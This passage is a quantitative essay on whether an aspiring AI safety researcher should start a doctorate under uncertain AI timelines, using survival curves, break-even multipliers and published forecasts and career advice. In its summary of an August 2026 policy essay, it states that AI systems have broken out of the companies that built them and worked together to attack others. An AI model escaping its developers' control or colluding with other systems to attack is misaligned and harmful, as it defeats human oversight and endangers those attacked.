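| Certain, year 7 | 5.00 | 2.00 | 3.50 | 2.25 | 1.50 |
| Certain, year 4 | 4.00 | 0 | none | none | none |
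| Evenly spread over 10 years | 3.75 | 1.25 | 4.00 | 2.50 | 1.60 |
| Constant yearly risk, median 10 years | 4.23 | 10.20 | 1.41 | 1.21 | 1.08 |

The student's own output matters most when time is short. With a constant yearly risk, raising p from 0 to 0.8 lowers the break-even multiplier by about 0.3. With a ten-year even spread, the same change lowers the multiplier by 2.4, from a level few graduates could reach to one that some might. An applicant who expects transformative AI early should therefore consider carefully how much useful research a programme would allow in the first few years.

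### The worst date is graduation day

The doctorate falls furthest behind the direct path if the deadline arrives at graduation, when the student has finished the training but not yet used it. With p at 0.5 and m at 1.5, a deadline one year into the degree leaves the student half a unit behind, and a deadline at graduation leaves them 2.5 units behind. The gap then shrinks by half a unit a year and closes at year ten. By year twenty, the graduate is five units ahead.

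Two distributions with the same median can give quite different answers. With p at 0.5, the break-even multiplier is 1.50 for a certain deadline at year ten, 1.39 for an even spread over twenty years and 1.21 for a constant yearly risk, although all three have a median of ten years. Spreading out the dates adds some deadlines during the degree, when the student has lost a few units of output at most, and some very late ones, which give a better-trained researcher time to gain far more. The difference is even larger with a median of five years. No doctorate with p below 1 can break even if the deadline is certain to fall at year five, but with an even spread over ten years, one with p at 0.5 breaks even if it makes the graduate two and a half times as productive.

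An applicant may have only a rough average to work with. In his interview on The Cognitive Revolution, Todd said that the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra had put the expected length of a marriage at ten years, averaging over different dates by which the world might become too strange to plan for. He thought ten years was a little long for planning a career. If ten years is the average time until the applicant's deadline, E + L is 10. At most five of those years fall within the degree, so at least five come after it, and with p at 0.5 the break-even multiplier is at most 1.5. Under a constant yearly risk with the same average, it would be about 1.32. Treating the average as a fixed date therefore gives the least favourable answer for the doctorate.

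### A curve from a real forecast

Real survival curves are less tidy, but their points can be joined with straight lines. The area under each line is the number of years it spans multiplied by the average of S at its two ends. Greenblatt's shares of decision importance put S at 0.95 in September 2027, 0.85 in January 2029 and 0.62 in September 2032. The first line spans 1.33 years and the second 3.67, which gives areas of 1.20 and 2.70, so E is 3.90.

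After graduation, the curve falls to 0.60 in January 2033 and 0.40 in January 2037, and the period up to that second date contributes 2.20 years to L. If the curve then falls by 5 percentage points a year, it reaches zero at the end of 2044 and adds another 1.60 years. L is then 3.80 years, and the break-even multiplier with p at 0.5 is about 1.51.

If the last 40% of the probability is instead spread evenly until the end of 2060, it adds 4.80 years and the multiplier falls to 1.28. The doctorate then has to raise output by 28% rather than by half. Refining the probabilities for later years may therefore matter more than refining those for 2028 and 2029.

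All these figures assume that the student graduates after five years. The median for American computer science doctorates is 5.7 years. At that length, with p still at 0.5, the break-even multiplier on Greenblatt's shares rises from 1.51 to 1.64 if the last 40% runs out by the end of 2044. With the ten-year even spread it rises from 2.5 to 3.2, because the eight extra months of study use up about a quarter of the useful time the graduate could have expected. With a constant yearly risk it rises only from 1.21 to 1.24. A student who expects an early deadline therefore has much more reason to choose a programme whose students finish on time.

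If results take a year to reach developers, a deadline that is certain to fall at year ten becomes a deadline at year nine for the researcher, and the multiplier rises from 1.50 to 1.63. With a constant yearly risk, the multiplier doesn't change, because the delay reduces E and L in the same proportion.

### An earlier shortcut, from 2023

Alex Lawsen, then an adviser at 80,000 Hours, made a simpler calculation in January 2023. He used a Metaculus forecast with a median AGI date of July 2027. The forecasters gave a 41% chance that AGI would arrive after January 2029, six years away, and a 9% chance that it had already arrived. Lawsen divided 41 by the remaining 91 and concluded that delaying a career by six years would leave it with 45% of its value. To be worthwhile, the delay would have to slightly more than double the person's impact.

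To illustrate the method, Lawsen assumed that work after the milestone would be useless, though he thought this very unlikely, and he warned against taking the forecast at face value. He also objected to treating a doctorate as a pure delay, and his main point was that personal fit should count for more than timelines. 80,000 Hours similarly advised in *80 000 hours new series on building skills* that whether to do a doctorate in machine learning "doesn't depend (much)" on timelines.

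Lawsen's 45% is the chance that the deadline has not passed by the end of the delay, given that it had not passed at the start. But someone who starts late may also have less time left. The share of value that survives a pure delay is the area after the delay divided by the whole area, which is L / (E + L) for a five-year delay. If the deadline is certain to fall at year ten, a five-year delay leaves Lawsen's measure at 100% but removes half of the working time.

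If the deadline is equally likely to fall at any point in the next ten years, his method gives 50% for a five-year delay and the area gives 25%. The area is lower because the deadline has only a 50% chance of not having passed by then, and if it hasn't, the person has an average of 2.5 years left, compared with five at the start.

If the yearly risk is constant, the two methods agree, giving 71% for the ten-year median. Someone who reaches year five before the deadline can then expect as many further years as they could at the start. Statisticians call this property memorylessness, and IEEE's *Exponential distribution* explains that the exponential is the only continuous distribution that has it. Lawsen's shortcut understates the loss from a delay if the yearly risk rises over time and overstates it if the risk falls.

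Lawsen's own example was of the second kind, because the yearly risk in the Metaculus forecast he used fell a long way over time. The forecast gave a 25% chance of AGI by August 2024 but an 11% chance that it would not arrive before 2050. Joining those points with straight lines and ignoring everything after 2049 gives an area of about 4.2 years during the six-year delay and 6.0 years after it. Someone who delays therefore keeps about 59% of the value and would have to become 1.7 times as productive to justify the delay, compared with 2.2 times on Lawsen's figure. Using a smooth curve after 2029 lowers the share kept to about 56%. On this forecast, the shortcut overstated how much value a delay removes.

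Lawsen also argued that because such forecasts are unreliable, people should flatten them by giving more weight to both earlier and later dates. The break-even multipliers support him, since spreading the dates around the same average makes the doctorate easier to justify. They give less support to the view that timelines hardly matter. With p at 0.5, the break-even multiplier is 1.21 in one row of the table and 2.5 in another, and many people might reach the first but fall far short of the second. A reader of Lawsen's post suggested that earlier forecasts should raise the level of personal fit needed to start a doctorate, which the break-even multiplier is one way to quantify.

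### How long training takes to pay for itself

Todd gave a rule of thumb for shorter training in the interview mentioned above. If someone can spend one year making themselves 20% more productive, they will recover the lost time after "roughly four or five years". The rule follows from the formula if the training lasts one year and the person does no useful work during it. E is then 1, p is 0 and m is 1.2:

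1.2 = 1 + 1 / L

L is therefore 5. The person gives up one unit and recovers 0.2 units a year for five years. If they still did a fifth of their usual work during the training year, they would give up only 0.8 units and recover them in four years, the lower end of Todd's range.

The five years start when the training ends, so the whole plan takes six. Over five years in total, the training falls just short, because four years at 1.2 units give 4.8 and five years of ordinary work give 5. The gain would have to be 25% to tie. Todd nevertheless used the rule to argue that such an investment makes sense even for someone planning only five years ahead. His written version uses a larger gain. In it, 80,000 Hours advises that a year spent becoming 30% more productive for the next four is roughly worthwhile, and four years at 1.3 units give 5.2.

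The same reasoning gives the payback time for training of any length. The number of useful years needed afterwards is:

(1 − p) × length of training / (m − 1)

The two-year master's degree in Multiplier's example, with a 40% gain and no useful work during the course, takes 2 / 0.4 = 5 years after graduation to break even, which is why it tied with a deadline at year seven. With p at 0.5, a five-year doctorate takes 12.5 years after graduation if it makes the person 20% more productive, five years if 50%, and 2.5 years if it doubles their output. At 20%, someone who started in September 2027 would break even in early 2045. Todd's example can make training sound like a safe choice on almost any timeline because the training in it lasts only a year.

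When the deadline is uncertain, L replaces the fixed number of years, and a short course becomes easier to justify. Under a constant yearly risk with a ten-year median, a year of pure training has to raise output by only about 7% to be worthwhile. Todd reached a similar figure in 2022 in a reply to *(Even) More Early-Career EAs Should Try AI Safety Technical Research* (tlevin, 2022), a forum post about careers for effective altruists, people who try to use evidence to do as much good as they can. The post estimated that a one-year delay removes 10–20% of the lifetime impact of a career in policy. It assumed that AI would arrive in roughly twenty years and that the person would win about four promotions by then, each tripling their impact. If the end date is fixed, a delay removes the last and most productive year.

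Todd objected that for most people twenty years was a median, which left a 50% chance of more time. He assumed a 5% risk each year and let productivity grow by 30% a year up to a hundred times its starting level. On those assumptions, a one-year delay reduced lifetime impact by 6.6%. A constant 5% risk accounts for 5 percentage points of that, however fast the person improves. The rest probably comes from retirement, because someone who starts a year later but retires at the same time also loses a final year of work. With a 40-year career, the total loss is just under 7%.

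tlevin replied that the risk might be low for a decade and rise in the 2030s. When Todd tried a yearly risk of 2% for ten years and 7% after that, the cost of the delay rose to about 8%, because more of the risk fell in the person's most productive years. The forecasts have since moved so much that few people would now choose those figures, but the exchange shows how the timing of the risk interacts with the growth of a career.

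### What the formula leaves out

Someone on the direct path usually gets better at the job, so a year's work in 2035 should count for more than a year's work in 2028. To allow for this, an applicant can multiply S(t) by the direct path's expected output in each year before measuring the areas. If that output grows by 10% a year and the deadline is certain to fall at year ten, the break-even multiplier drops from 1.50 to 1.31, because more of the person's output comes in the later years. The lower multiplier may still be harder to reach, because the graduate has to be 31% more productive than a colleague with five or more years of experience, rather than 50% more productive than a beginner.

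The advantage of a doctorate may not last for a whole career either. Under the constant yearly risk, the low break-even multiplier of 1.21 depends on the graduate staying ahead for decades. If the advantage disappears ten years after graduation, only the extra output between years five and fifteen can make up for the output lost during the doctorate, and the break-even multiplier rises to 1.41. An argument for the doctorate that relies on the chance of a late deadline therefore also depends on whether what the graduate learned in 2030 would still help in 2050.

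The calculation also leaves out leverage. An applicant can include it by reweighting the possible deadlines, as Multiplier does, before drawing the survival curve. It isn't obvious which way this moves the answer. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) tentatively concludes that work to prevent an AI takeover has the most leverage on timelines of two to ten years, towards the shorter end for people who can work on the problem directly. For work on making the future go better if no takeover happens, it favours timelines of more than ten years.

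Total output may also be the wrong measure for some people, such as policy advisers, for whom the chance of being ready at a critical moment matters more. Todd expects the most consequential moments to come when companies deploy truly advanced systems or governments sign important treaties, and he advises people to be in the best position to help by then.

The value pE + mL assumes that the student stays for five years and graduates, but many don't. A student who sees the deadline approaching can leave after two years and lose less output, while one who leaves for other reasons may never gain the multiplier that justified starting.

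## Weigh the short-timeline worlds against the long ones

Someone who expects transformative AI within ten years can still have good reason to start a doctorate. Later arrival dates may be less likely, but they account for most of the useful work a graduate could expect to do. How strongly this supports starting a doctorate depends mainly on how likely those dates are and on whether a year of research has more effect when time is short.

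### Why uncertainty can favour the doctorate

If p is again 0.5 and m is 1.5, the doctorate's advantage over the direct path falls by half a unit for each year later the deadline comes, up to graduation. For deadlines after graduation, it rises at the same rate. Changing m changes how fast the advantage rises, but it still falls and then rises whenever p is below 1 and m is above 1.

A curve of this shape is convex, meaning a straight line between any two points on it never runs below it, so uncertainty about the date can raise the doctorate's average advantage. If the deadline is certain to fall at year ten, the two options tie. If it is equally likely to fall at year two or year eighteen, the average date is still year ten, but the student ends up 1 unit behind in the first case and 4 units ahead in the second, an average gain of 1.5 units.

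Spreading out the possible arrival dates raises the doctorate's expected value only if some fall before graduation and others after. If transformative AI is equally likely to arrive in year six or year fourteen, both after graduation, the student ends up either 2 units behind or 2 units ahead, and the average is again zero.

E and L, the expected useful years during and after the degree, show the same thing. Together they make up the average time until the deadline, and the doctorate's expected advantage is:

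(m − p)L − (1 − p)(E + L)

Spreading the dates around the same average doesn't change the second term and can't lower L, so it can't make the doctorate a worse choice when m is above p.

Greater uncertainty about the deadline may still not help enough to make the doctorate worthwhile. A deadline certain to fall at year four leaves the student 2 units behind, while equal chances of year one and year seven leave them 1 unit behind on average. New forecasts also tend to change both the average and the spread. An applicant who becomes less certain but expects the deadline several years sooner may find the doctorate less attractive than before.

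### A 60% chance of a short timeline

Suppose there is a 60% chance that the deadline falls in the ten years after September 2027 (the short worlds) and a 40% chance that it falls in the following twenty years (the long worlds), with every date equally likely within each period. The 40% is close to the share of importance that Greenblatt assigns to the years after 2036.

In the short worlds, E is 3.75 and L is 1.25, as in the earlier example of an even spread over ten years. In the long worlds, the student always graduates in time and has an average of 15 useful years afterwards. Weighting the two groups by their probabilities gives:

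- E = 0.6 × 3.75 + 0.4 × 5 = 4.25
- L = 0.6 × 1.25 + 0.4 × 15 = 6.75
- break-even multiplier with p at 0.5 = 1 + 0.5 × 4.25 / 6.75 = 1.31

For the short-timeline worlds alone, the required multiplier would be 2.5. Including the long-timeline worlds lowers it to 1.31 because they account for 6 of the 6.75 useful years after the degree (89%), despite having only a 40% chance.

The median deadline in this example is January 2036, a little over eight years after the start. An applicant who treated that median as a fixed date would calculate a break-even multiplier of 1.75 and might turn down a doctorate that was worth doing. With m at 1.5, the doctorate is 1.25 units ahead on average, although it has a 60% chance of being the worse choice.

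The next table changes the probability of the long worlds and keeps everything else the same.

| Chance of a long world | Break-even multiplier, p = 0.5 | Share of useful post-degree years in long worlds |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0% | 2.50 | 0% |
| 5% | 1.98 | 39% |
| 10% | 1.74 | 57% |
| 20% | 1.50 | 75% |
| 40% | 1.31 | 89% |
| 60% | 1.24 | 95% |

Someone who is certain that transformative AI will arrive within the decade, and that their research will stop mattering when it does, can't use this argument because they have no long-timeline worlds to include in the average. They have to judge the doctorate by the first row of the table, or by a survival curve that falls even faster.

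The drop from 2.50 to 1.98 in the second row is a reason for caution as well as hope. A 5% chance is hard to tell apart from a 2% or 10% chance, and few people think as carefully about the 2040s as about the next three years. An applicant who already wants to do a doctorate can easily persuade themselves that the tail is slightly more likely than it is.

The calculation also assumes that graduates keep their advantage for up to 25 years. It may not last that long. In *Broad Timelines*, Ord expects that if transformative AI arrives in 2035, the main techniques will have changed by then, and perhaps the leading companies and the politics of AI as well. He notes that large language models didn't exist nine years before he was writing. A student who learns general research skills may keep most of their advantage through such changes, but one who learns the quirks of current systems probably won't.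 If the advantage disappears ten years after graduation, the break-even multiplier in the 60/40 example rises from 1.31 to 1.47.

### Planning for one date at a time

*Aspiring AI safety researchers should ~argmax over AGI timelines*, a short forum post, offers a simpler rule. In mathematics, the argmax is the option that gives the highest value, and the tilde means "roughly". The author had met many newcomers who dropped everything for projects that might pay off soon, though they didn't have the experience to add much on a short timeline. The post asks such a person to:

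1. Write down the probability that AGI arrives in 2027, in 2032 and in 2042.
2. Write a plan for each date, as if that date were certain.
3. Estimate how much each plan would lower the chance of an AI catastrophe if its date were right.
4. Multiply each estimate by the probability of its date, and follow the plan with the highest result.

The exercise makes people consider a late date seriously and admit how little they might achieve by an early one. The dates need updating, since 2027 is now the year the degree would begin. The author was happy for readers to choose their own dates. One commenter, who put most of the probability within five years, suggested 2024, 2026 and 2028, but none of these is late enough for a doctorate to be worthwhile.

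The rule's more serious fault is that it scores each plan only in the world it was made for. A doctorate begun with 2042 in mind still produces something if the deadline comes in 2032, and a person who starts work at once doesn't stop in 2032 if the deadline turns out to be later. Ignoring this can lead to the wrong choice in the 60/40 example. Suppose the doctorate raises later output by only 20%. In the long worlds, it yields 20.5 units and the direct path yields 20, so someone certain of a long world would narrowly choose the doctorate. In the short worlds, the direct path is clearly better.

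| Plan | Short worlds (60%) | Long worlds (40%) | Score in its own worlds only | Score in all worlds |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Direct path | 5.0 | 20.0 | 3.0 | 11.0 |
| Doctorate, m = 1.2 | 3.4 | 20.5 | 8.2 | 10.2 |

The argmax rule favours the doctorate by 8.2 to 3.0, but scoring both plans in every world favours the direct path by 11.0 to 10.2. The rule credits the doctorate with everything the person could do in a long-timeline world, even though they could have done nearly all of it without the degree.

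A commenter suggested nearly this correction, proposing that people compare strategies over successive periods. For example, someone would follow one plan until 2027, revise it if AGI hadn't arrived, and judge the whole sequence together.

*Planning 80000 hours at the plausible end of the world*, an essay by a first-year university student, compares a sprint into technical research with staying at university to build foundations. The student scores the sprint at 5 and the slower plan at 0 on a short timeline, and the sprint at 2 and the slower plan at 50 on a medium timeline. If the two timelines are equally likely, the expected values are 3.5 for the sprint and 25 for the slower plan. The sprint has the higher expected value only for someone at least 91% confident in the short timeline.

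The student says these numbers are made up and invites readers to use others. The result depends heavily on which numbers are used. It seems odd that someone who starts at once should achieve less on the medium timeline, where they have more time, than on the short one. If the sprint were worth 20 on the medium timeline, the threshold would fall to about 86%. If the slower plan were also worth 25 there instead of 50, the threshold would be 50%. In the 60/40 example with m at 1.5, the threshold is 80%.

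The student had argued in the essay that people can learn most things, so timelines might guide the choice of skill better than natural aptitude does. A reader who works outside AI replied that everyone they had seen have an impact felt drawn to their subject, and that genuine interest prevents burnout. If that's right, the 50 units apply to someone who enjoys years of slow study, and another person on the same plan might produce far less.

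Readers of the argmax post raised several objections to its inputs. One thought newcomers overestimate how long they need before they can contribute. A few people had done useful work within their first year, though they generally already had a background in machine learning, and several respected senior researchers had only a few years of experience. Another said that prospective doctoral students often dismiss short timelines because they expect to have almost no impact on them, without having looked into governance or outreach. Both objections raise the value of the direct path in short-timeline worlds, especially for people who have a specific opportunity to start now.

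The same commenter worried about near ties. Suppose someone would have eight times as much impact on a long timeline but thinks a short one is seven times as likely. Under the rule, they would spend years preparing for a future they don't expect, which some people would find hard to keep up. A small lead in a calculation with made-up inputs is a poor reason to accept that strain.

Planning as if each date were certain also gives a person no reason to look for evidence. One reader pointed out that frequently revisiting a plan is of little use if the plan doesn't teach you anything about timelines or your own abilities. Trying research for a few months before applying would teach you something about both. Another commenter used a mathematical rule of thumb, which is to spend about 37% of the available time exploring before committing. With a median of fifteen years left, that allowed five or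 six years of exploration. Counting the years the commenter had already spent as a software engineer left about three. Counting a computer science degree as well left less than one, so the rule gave little guidance until the commenter had decided when exploration began.

The post anticipates some of these difficulties. People who dislike the risk of achieving nothing might choose a plan that works reasonably well for all three dates, or set a minimum contribution they want to make if AGI comes early. Some projects that could help soon are also good preparation for later work. The post also considers what would happen if everyone followed the rule. One reader replied that if many newcomers left for doctorates, the field would produce less research in the meantime, though there might also be fewer weak papers, and the students' publications might attract more academics. A funder or adviser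 who influences dozens of people has to consider that balance, though one applicant's choice hardly affects it.

### When a unit of work is worth more

So far, a unit of research has counted equally in every world, but its leverage can differ between them. If a year of work does three times as much good in the short worlds as in the long ones, the short worlds should get three times the weight, and the break-even multiplier in the 60/40 example rises from 1.31 to 1.53. If it does a third as much good in the short worlds, the multiplier falls to 1.22. Tripling the weight has the same effect as raising the probability of the short worlds from 60% to 82%.

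With m at 1.5, the doctorate stays ahead until work in the short worlds is worth about 2.7 times as much as work in the long ones. A commenter on Lawsen's *Whether you should do a PhD doesn't depend much on timelines* (2023) suggested that a community giving equal chances to short, medium and long timelines might put 70% of its effort into timelines under ten years and 15% into each of the others. Treating those shares as weights would make work in the short worlds worth 4.7 times as much as work in the long ones and raise the break-even multiplier to 1.66.

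#### Neglect, predictability and danger

The main reason to expect more leverage in the short worlds is that fewer people will have worked on the problem by the time it matters. A reader of the argmax post thought that one researcher was more useful in a field of 300 than in a field of 1,500. The first commenter on *Broad Timelines* adds that people can aim their work more accurately at a near date, because less will have changed by then. The commenter also thinks that riskier worlds offer more leverage for most kinds of work, and that work aimed at short timelines transfers to long ones better than the reverse.

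The danger's effect on leverage is less clear. Someone who thinks humanity will probably cope with a slow transition will see most of the danger in fast ones and want to work on those. But if a fast transition is almost certain to end badly, one more researcher may make little difference. Another commenter on Ord's essay argued that shorter timelines make it less likely that research will solve alignment in time, and so make efforts to delay AI more attractive. On that view, the short-timeline worlds could matter enormously and still be a poor reason to start technical research.

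#### A growing field

Field growth also changes the relative value of early and late work within the same world. The commenter on Lawsen's post estimated in 2023 that the AI safety community was growing by more than 40% a year and might still be growing by 10–20% a year when the danger arrived. On that basis, doing a year of community building one year earlier would make it 10–20% more valuable. The commenter also argued that some research has to happen in sequence, so ten people working for ten years achieve far more than a hundred people working for one.

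The doctorate would be much harder to justify if the value of research fell by a similar proportion each year. If a year's work is worth 10% more than the same work done a year later, the break-even multiplier in the 60/40 example rises from 1.31 to 1.75. If it is worth 20% more, the multiplier rises to 2.4. Both increases are larger than the one from tripling the leverage of the short worlds, because the decline also applies in the long worlds, where the graduate was supposed to make up for the time spent on the degree.

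Lawsen replied that several omitted effects point the other way. Researchers working just before AGI will have a much better idea of what it looks like. If a field grows mostly by adding junior people, experienced researchers may become more valuable because there are more people to direct. He also objected to treating a doctorate like postponed community building, because a community builder who starts later does the same work later, whereas a doctoral student mainly gives up the most junior years of a career. The commenter agreed that work might become more valuable closer to the event.

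These effects could roughly cancel out. If a person on the direct path becomes 10% more productive each year, while the growth of the field makes each unit of work worth about 10% less, the value of their year's work stays the same and the multiplier returns to 1.31. An applicant who allows for field growth but not for experience therefore undervalues the doctorate, and the reverse mistake overvalues it.

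#### Forethought's estimates

Forethought's note on leverage, published in January 2026, considers scenarios in which companies fully automate AI research by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045, leaving aside how likely each date is. For work on preventing an AI takeover, leverage then depends on how much someone can reduce the risk and how good the future would be if no takeover happened. Most discussion covers the first factor, and the note's main contribution is a numerical estimate of the second.

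Two people separately estimated the chances of avoiding four further failures in a world without a takeover, and each multiplied those chances together. The first failure is that fewer than twenty people end up controlling nearly everything. The second is that another catastrophe, such as a pandemic or a great-power war, does lasting damage. The third is that humanity gives power to people whose values wouldn't lead to a good future even after careful reflection. The fourth is that people reflect badly or can't reconcile different values.

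One set of estimates makes the future worth 1.29 times as much with automation in 2035 as in 2027, and the other 1.54 times. Someone would therefore have to reduce takeover risk by 29% or 54% more on the 2027 timeline to add as much value as on the 2035 timeline. Both sets also make the future worth more with automation in 2035 than in 2045, by factors of 1.93 and 1.58 respectively. The 1.93 figure looks slightly too high, because the four probabilities given for 2045 multiply to about 0.16 and the note uses 0.14.

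The middle date, 2035, scores best because people would have had longer than in 2027 to understand AI and prepare for it, and progress would probably be slower after automation. In 2027, very rapid progress might let one company or government gain overwhelming power before institutions could respond. Both estimators think China is much more likely to lead by 2045, and they consider extreme concentration of power more likely under Chinese than American leadership. With the 2045 date, they also expect more years of exposure to war and engineered pandemics before AI is good enough to help prevent them.

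These ratios don't translate directly into the 60/40 example, because both 2027 and 2035 fall within its short worlds or just before them. In the printed figures, futures on the two earlier dates are worth between 1.0 and 1.9 times as much as those on 2045. Weighting the short worlds by any factor in that range puts the break-even multiplier between 1.31 and 1.43. These weights cover only the value of the future, so an applicant still has to estimate how much they could reduce the risk.

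Forethought thinks experienced researchers and policymakers who can start at once probably have enough extra influence on short timelines to outweigh the difference in value between short and long ones. On short timelines, money would be hard to spend well quickly, so capable people would be scarcer than funds. But there would also be little time to train and absorb new researchers. A typical doctoral applicant is much more like those new researchers than like the experienced group, though an applicant who already works with a safety team might belong to the latter.

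On longer timelines, the field will have more people and money, and governments may be handling some of the danger. Someone starting now would have time to become useful but might find fewer neglected problems left. According to the note, the current AI safety community is also likely to lose influence, particularly if governments take over AI projects or development moves to China. So it is hard to argue that a well-trained researcher would have much more or much less leverage in 2045 than in 2030.

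The authors trust the idea more than their numbers. They had expected longer timelines to lead to better futures, but changed their minds while making the estimates, mainly because of the point about China. They say that a slightly different model, or the same exercise on another day, could easily have put the 2027 timeline first. Given how weak the evidence is, it seems reasonable to try leverage ratios from one-third to three and see whether the decision changes. In the 60/40 example, the decision stays the same across that range if the applicant expects a multiplier of 1.8, but changes if they expect 1.4. In the second case, they should look for a better reason to choose either option.

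### If the next few years decide most

An August 2026 essay on careers in AI policy takes the case for short-timeline worlds much further. Its author thinks ordinary career advice assumes, usually without saying so, that the world someone works in will resemble the one they trained for. That assumption used to be safe enough. Now AI systems have broken out of the companies that built them and worked together to attack others, and governments are considering policies that few people would have taken seriously four months earlier. The author expects AI research to become fully automatable in around four years, and sees about a 10% chance that this will be possible within one year.

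The author imagines a person in an ordinary career achieving about two points of impact a year for more than thirty years, so it makes sense to spend the first few years on credentials even though little happens in them. But the author thinks that in the coming years, a few short periods will account for most of what a person ever achieves. Nobody can predict when those periods will come, so people need to prepare broadly, stay close to where decisions happen and be free to move quickly.

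The essay compares this with March 2020, when COVID-19 suddenly made years of pandemic planning relevant. Some of the people who mattered most had spent those years writing the plans, while others had no special preparation but were well placed and reacted fast. The people who mattered most weren't always the epidemiologists with the best credentials. The author therefore recommends combining steady work now with the relationships and freedom needed to act when a crisis comes.

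The author concludes from this that a six-year PhD before doing anything useful seems "insane" if the next one to four years are especially important. Newcomers can still catch up, because many problems in AI policy are so new that nobody has more than a couple of years' head start. The author has seen people go from knowing very little to leading a narrow subject within twelve months. They advise newcomers to study how those people did it, try many small projects and reconsider their plans every few months, since an idea that policymakers ignored in March might succeed in August.

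The conclusion follows if the premise is right. If a year of work before September 2030 is worth ten times as much as a later year, then in the 60/40 example a little over three-quarters of what someone could achieve on the direct path comes before that date. A five-year doctorate with p at 0.5 would have to make the graduate 3.1 times as productive, compared with 1.31 times if all years counted equally. A six-year degree with no useful output along the way would have to make them almost six times as productive, compared with 1.81 times if all years counted equally.

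The argument therefore rests mostly on the claim that the next few years matter far more than all the others, but the essay offers examples of recent change more than evidence about what will remain undecided after 2030. Its author accepts that well-informed people disagree about what happens once AI research is automated, and mentions the possibilities that people agree to hold off or that much more remains for humans to do. Either would leave a graduate with something to work on.

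Ord's *Broad Timelines* answers this reasoning directly, though it wasn't written as a reply. He lists completing a PhD, founding a research field and building an organisation among projects that usually lose to quicker ones if you consider only the next three years, but can be very valuable if you look further ahead. Ord guesses that when someone's best option would take five to ten years to produce results, it remains the best about half the time after they allow for AI timelines. It can remain the best even after a large discount because people's best option is often several times better than their second best.

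Ord bases that guess on a median of 2038 for transformative AI, so someone with an earlier distribution should expect fewer long projects to survive. He also accepts that AI safety is probably more neglected now than it will be later, and that in some cases this matters more than the chance of finishing too late. Some of his examples have larger possible gains than a doctorate. He helped found Giving What We Can, which encourages people to donate part of their income, and more than 10,000 people have joined it in 17 years. An organisation can multiply one person's effort thousands of times by recruiting others, whereas doubling a graduate's research output would be a good result for a doctorate.

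The essay's description of a doctorate also fits few real ones. Students publish research before they graduate, and a student interested in policy can advise officials or organise people on campus during the degree. Someone who rules out a PhD because they expect to have no influence until they finish is mistaken about the degree, whatever they believe about timelines.

The essay's argument is stronger on how quickly people can learn policy. If a focused person can read almost everything on a narrow policy question in a few months and become a leading expert in a year, a long degree may add little to their work even in 2045. Their graduate multiplier would be close to 1, so they would never make up for the years spent studying, however much time they had afterwards. A person who wants to design experiments or prove theorems may need longer to become good at it, so a doctorate can be worthwhile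 for them even if the same timelines rule it out for a future policy adviser.

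## Estimate what a student produces before graduating

Most of the examples so far assume that a student does half as much useful research each year as they would on the direct path, a student output rate, p, of 0.5. An applicant can replace that figure with an estimate for a particular programme.

### A year-by-year estimate

For each year of the degree, an applicant can estimate what share of their working time will be left for research after courses, exams and teaching. They can also estimate what share of that research would address questions that matter for safety. The rest of the research might go into a project that the supervisor's grant pays for, or into extra experiments that reviewers want. Multiplying the two estimates gives the share of working time spent on useful research.

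New employees on the direct path also spend time learning, sitting in meetings and working on things that turn out not to matter, so the table below assumes that they would spend 80% of their working time on useful safety research. Dividing the student's share by 80% gives p for each year.

| Year | Time left for research | Share of research that matters for safety | Useful share of working time | p for the year |
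|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 40% | 40% | 16% | 0.20 |
| 2 | 60% | 40% | 24% | 0.30 |
| 3 | 80% | 60% | 48% | 0.60 |
| 4 | 80% | 70% | 56% | 0.70 |
| 5 | 80% | 70% | 56% | 0.70 |

This imaginary student takes courses and teaches for most of the first year, works mainly on the supervisor's project until the end of the second year, and then gets more say over what to study. The student spends some of the last year writing up the thesis and applying for jobs. The simple average is 0.50.

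That average is slightly too generous, because this student does the least in the years that are most likely to come before the deadline. Each year's p should count in proportion to the area under the survival curve in that year. If A₁ is the area in the first year, A₂ the area in the second and so on, then:

p = (p₁A₁ + p₂A₂ + p₃A₃ + p₄A₄ + p₅A₅) / E

With an even spread over ten years, the five areas are 0.95, 0.85, 0.75, 0.65 and 0.55, and E is their sum, 3.75. The student produces an expected 1.74 units, so p is 0.46 and the break-even multiplier is 2.61 instead of 2.50. If the student did the same five years in reverse order, p would be 0.54. A programme that lets students start research in the first month therefore has an advantage over one that fills the first year with classes, even if both leave the same total time for research.

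Delay also matters if a student's results take longer than an employee's to reach the people who need them. The last column of the next table assumes that the student's work takes one year longer to have an effect.

| Deadline | p, weighted by the survival curve | p with an extra year's delay |
|---|---:|---:|
| Constant yearly risk, median 10 years | 0.48 | 0.45 |
| Greenblatt's decision shares | 0.48 | 0.44 |
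| Evenly spread over 10 years | 0.46 | 0.40 |
| Certain, end of year 2 | 0.25 | 0.10 |

On the first three curves, the weighting makes little difference and the delay somewhat more. Both matter a great deal if the deadline comes in the first two years, when this student has hardly begun.

### How much doctoral students publish

Papers are a poor measure of useful safety research, but they are what people have counted. Scheitle, Stein and DiGregorio (2026), in *Graduate student publishing in the United States*, asked 1,712 graduate students in six natural and social sciences how many peer-reviewed articles they had published. A little over half of those in their first two years had published none, compared with just over 40% of those in their third year and just over 30% in their fourth. Among students in their fifth year or later, 20% had published none and about 20% had published five or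 more.

These are running totals for different students, not a record of each student's output by year. The question also didn't exclude articles from before the doctorate, so some of the early ones may come from a previous job or degree. But papers appear well after the research is done, so someone who first publishes in the third year was probably doing the research in the second. The rise in output over time in the sample profile seems reasonable, but p in the second year could easily be higher than 0.30.

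Students who did research as undergraduates had published about 49% more than otherwise similar students who hadn't, so an applicant who has already worked in a laboratory can expect a faster start. That experience would also help in a job, so it raises p only if it helps more in the doctorate than in the job.

*Gender and the Publication Output of Graduate Students* (Pezzoni, Mairesse and colleagues, 2016) followed 933 people who earned doctorates in engineering and natural science at the California Institute of Technology between 2004 and 2009. They averaged 0.86 papers a year over about five and a half years. To allow for publication delays, the study credited each year with the average number of papers from that year and the next two. Students who published in their first year tended to publish more later.

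Caltech is very selective, and the average across a whole country is lower. Corsini, Pezzoni and Visentin (2022), in *What makes a productive Ph.D. student?*, studied 77,143 people who earned French doctorates in science, engineering and mathematics between 2000 and 2014. On average, they published 2.37 papers between the start of the degree and the year after the thesis defence, or roughly half a paper a year, and 32% published none. Output varied widely, with a standard deviation of 2.99 papers. The study measured many characteristics of the students, their supervisors and their fellow students, but together these explained only 14% of the variation in the number of papers, so applicants can't expect to predict their own output closely from them.

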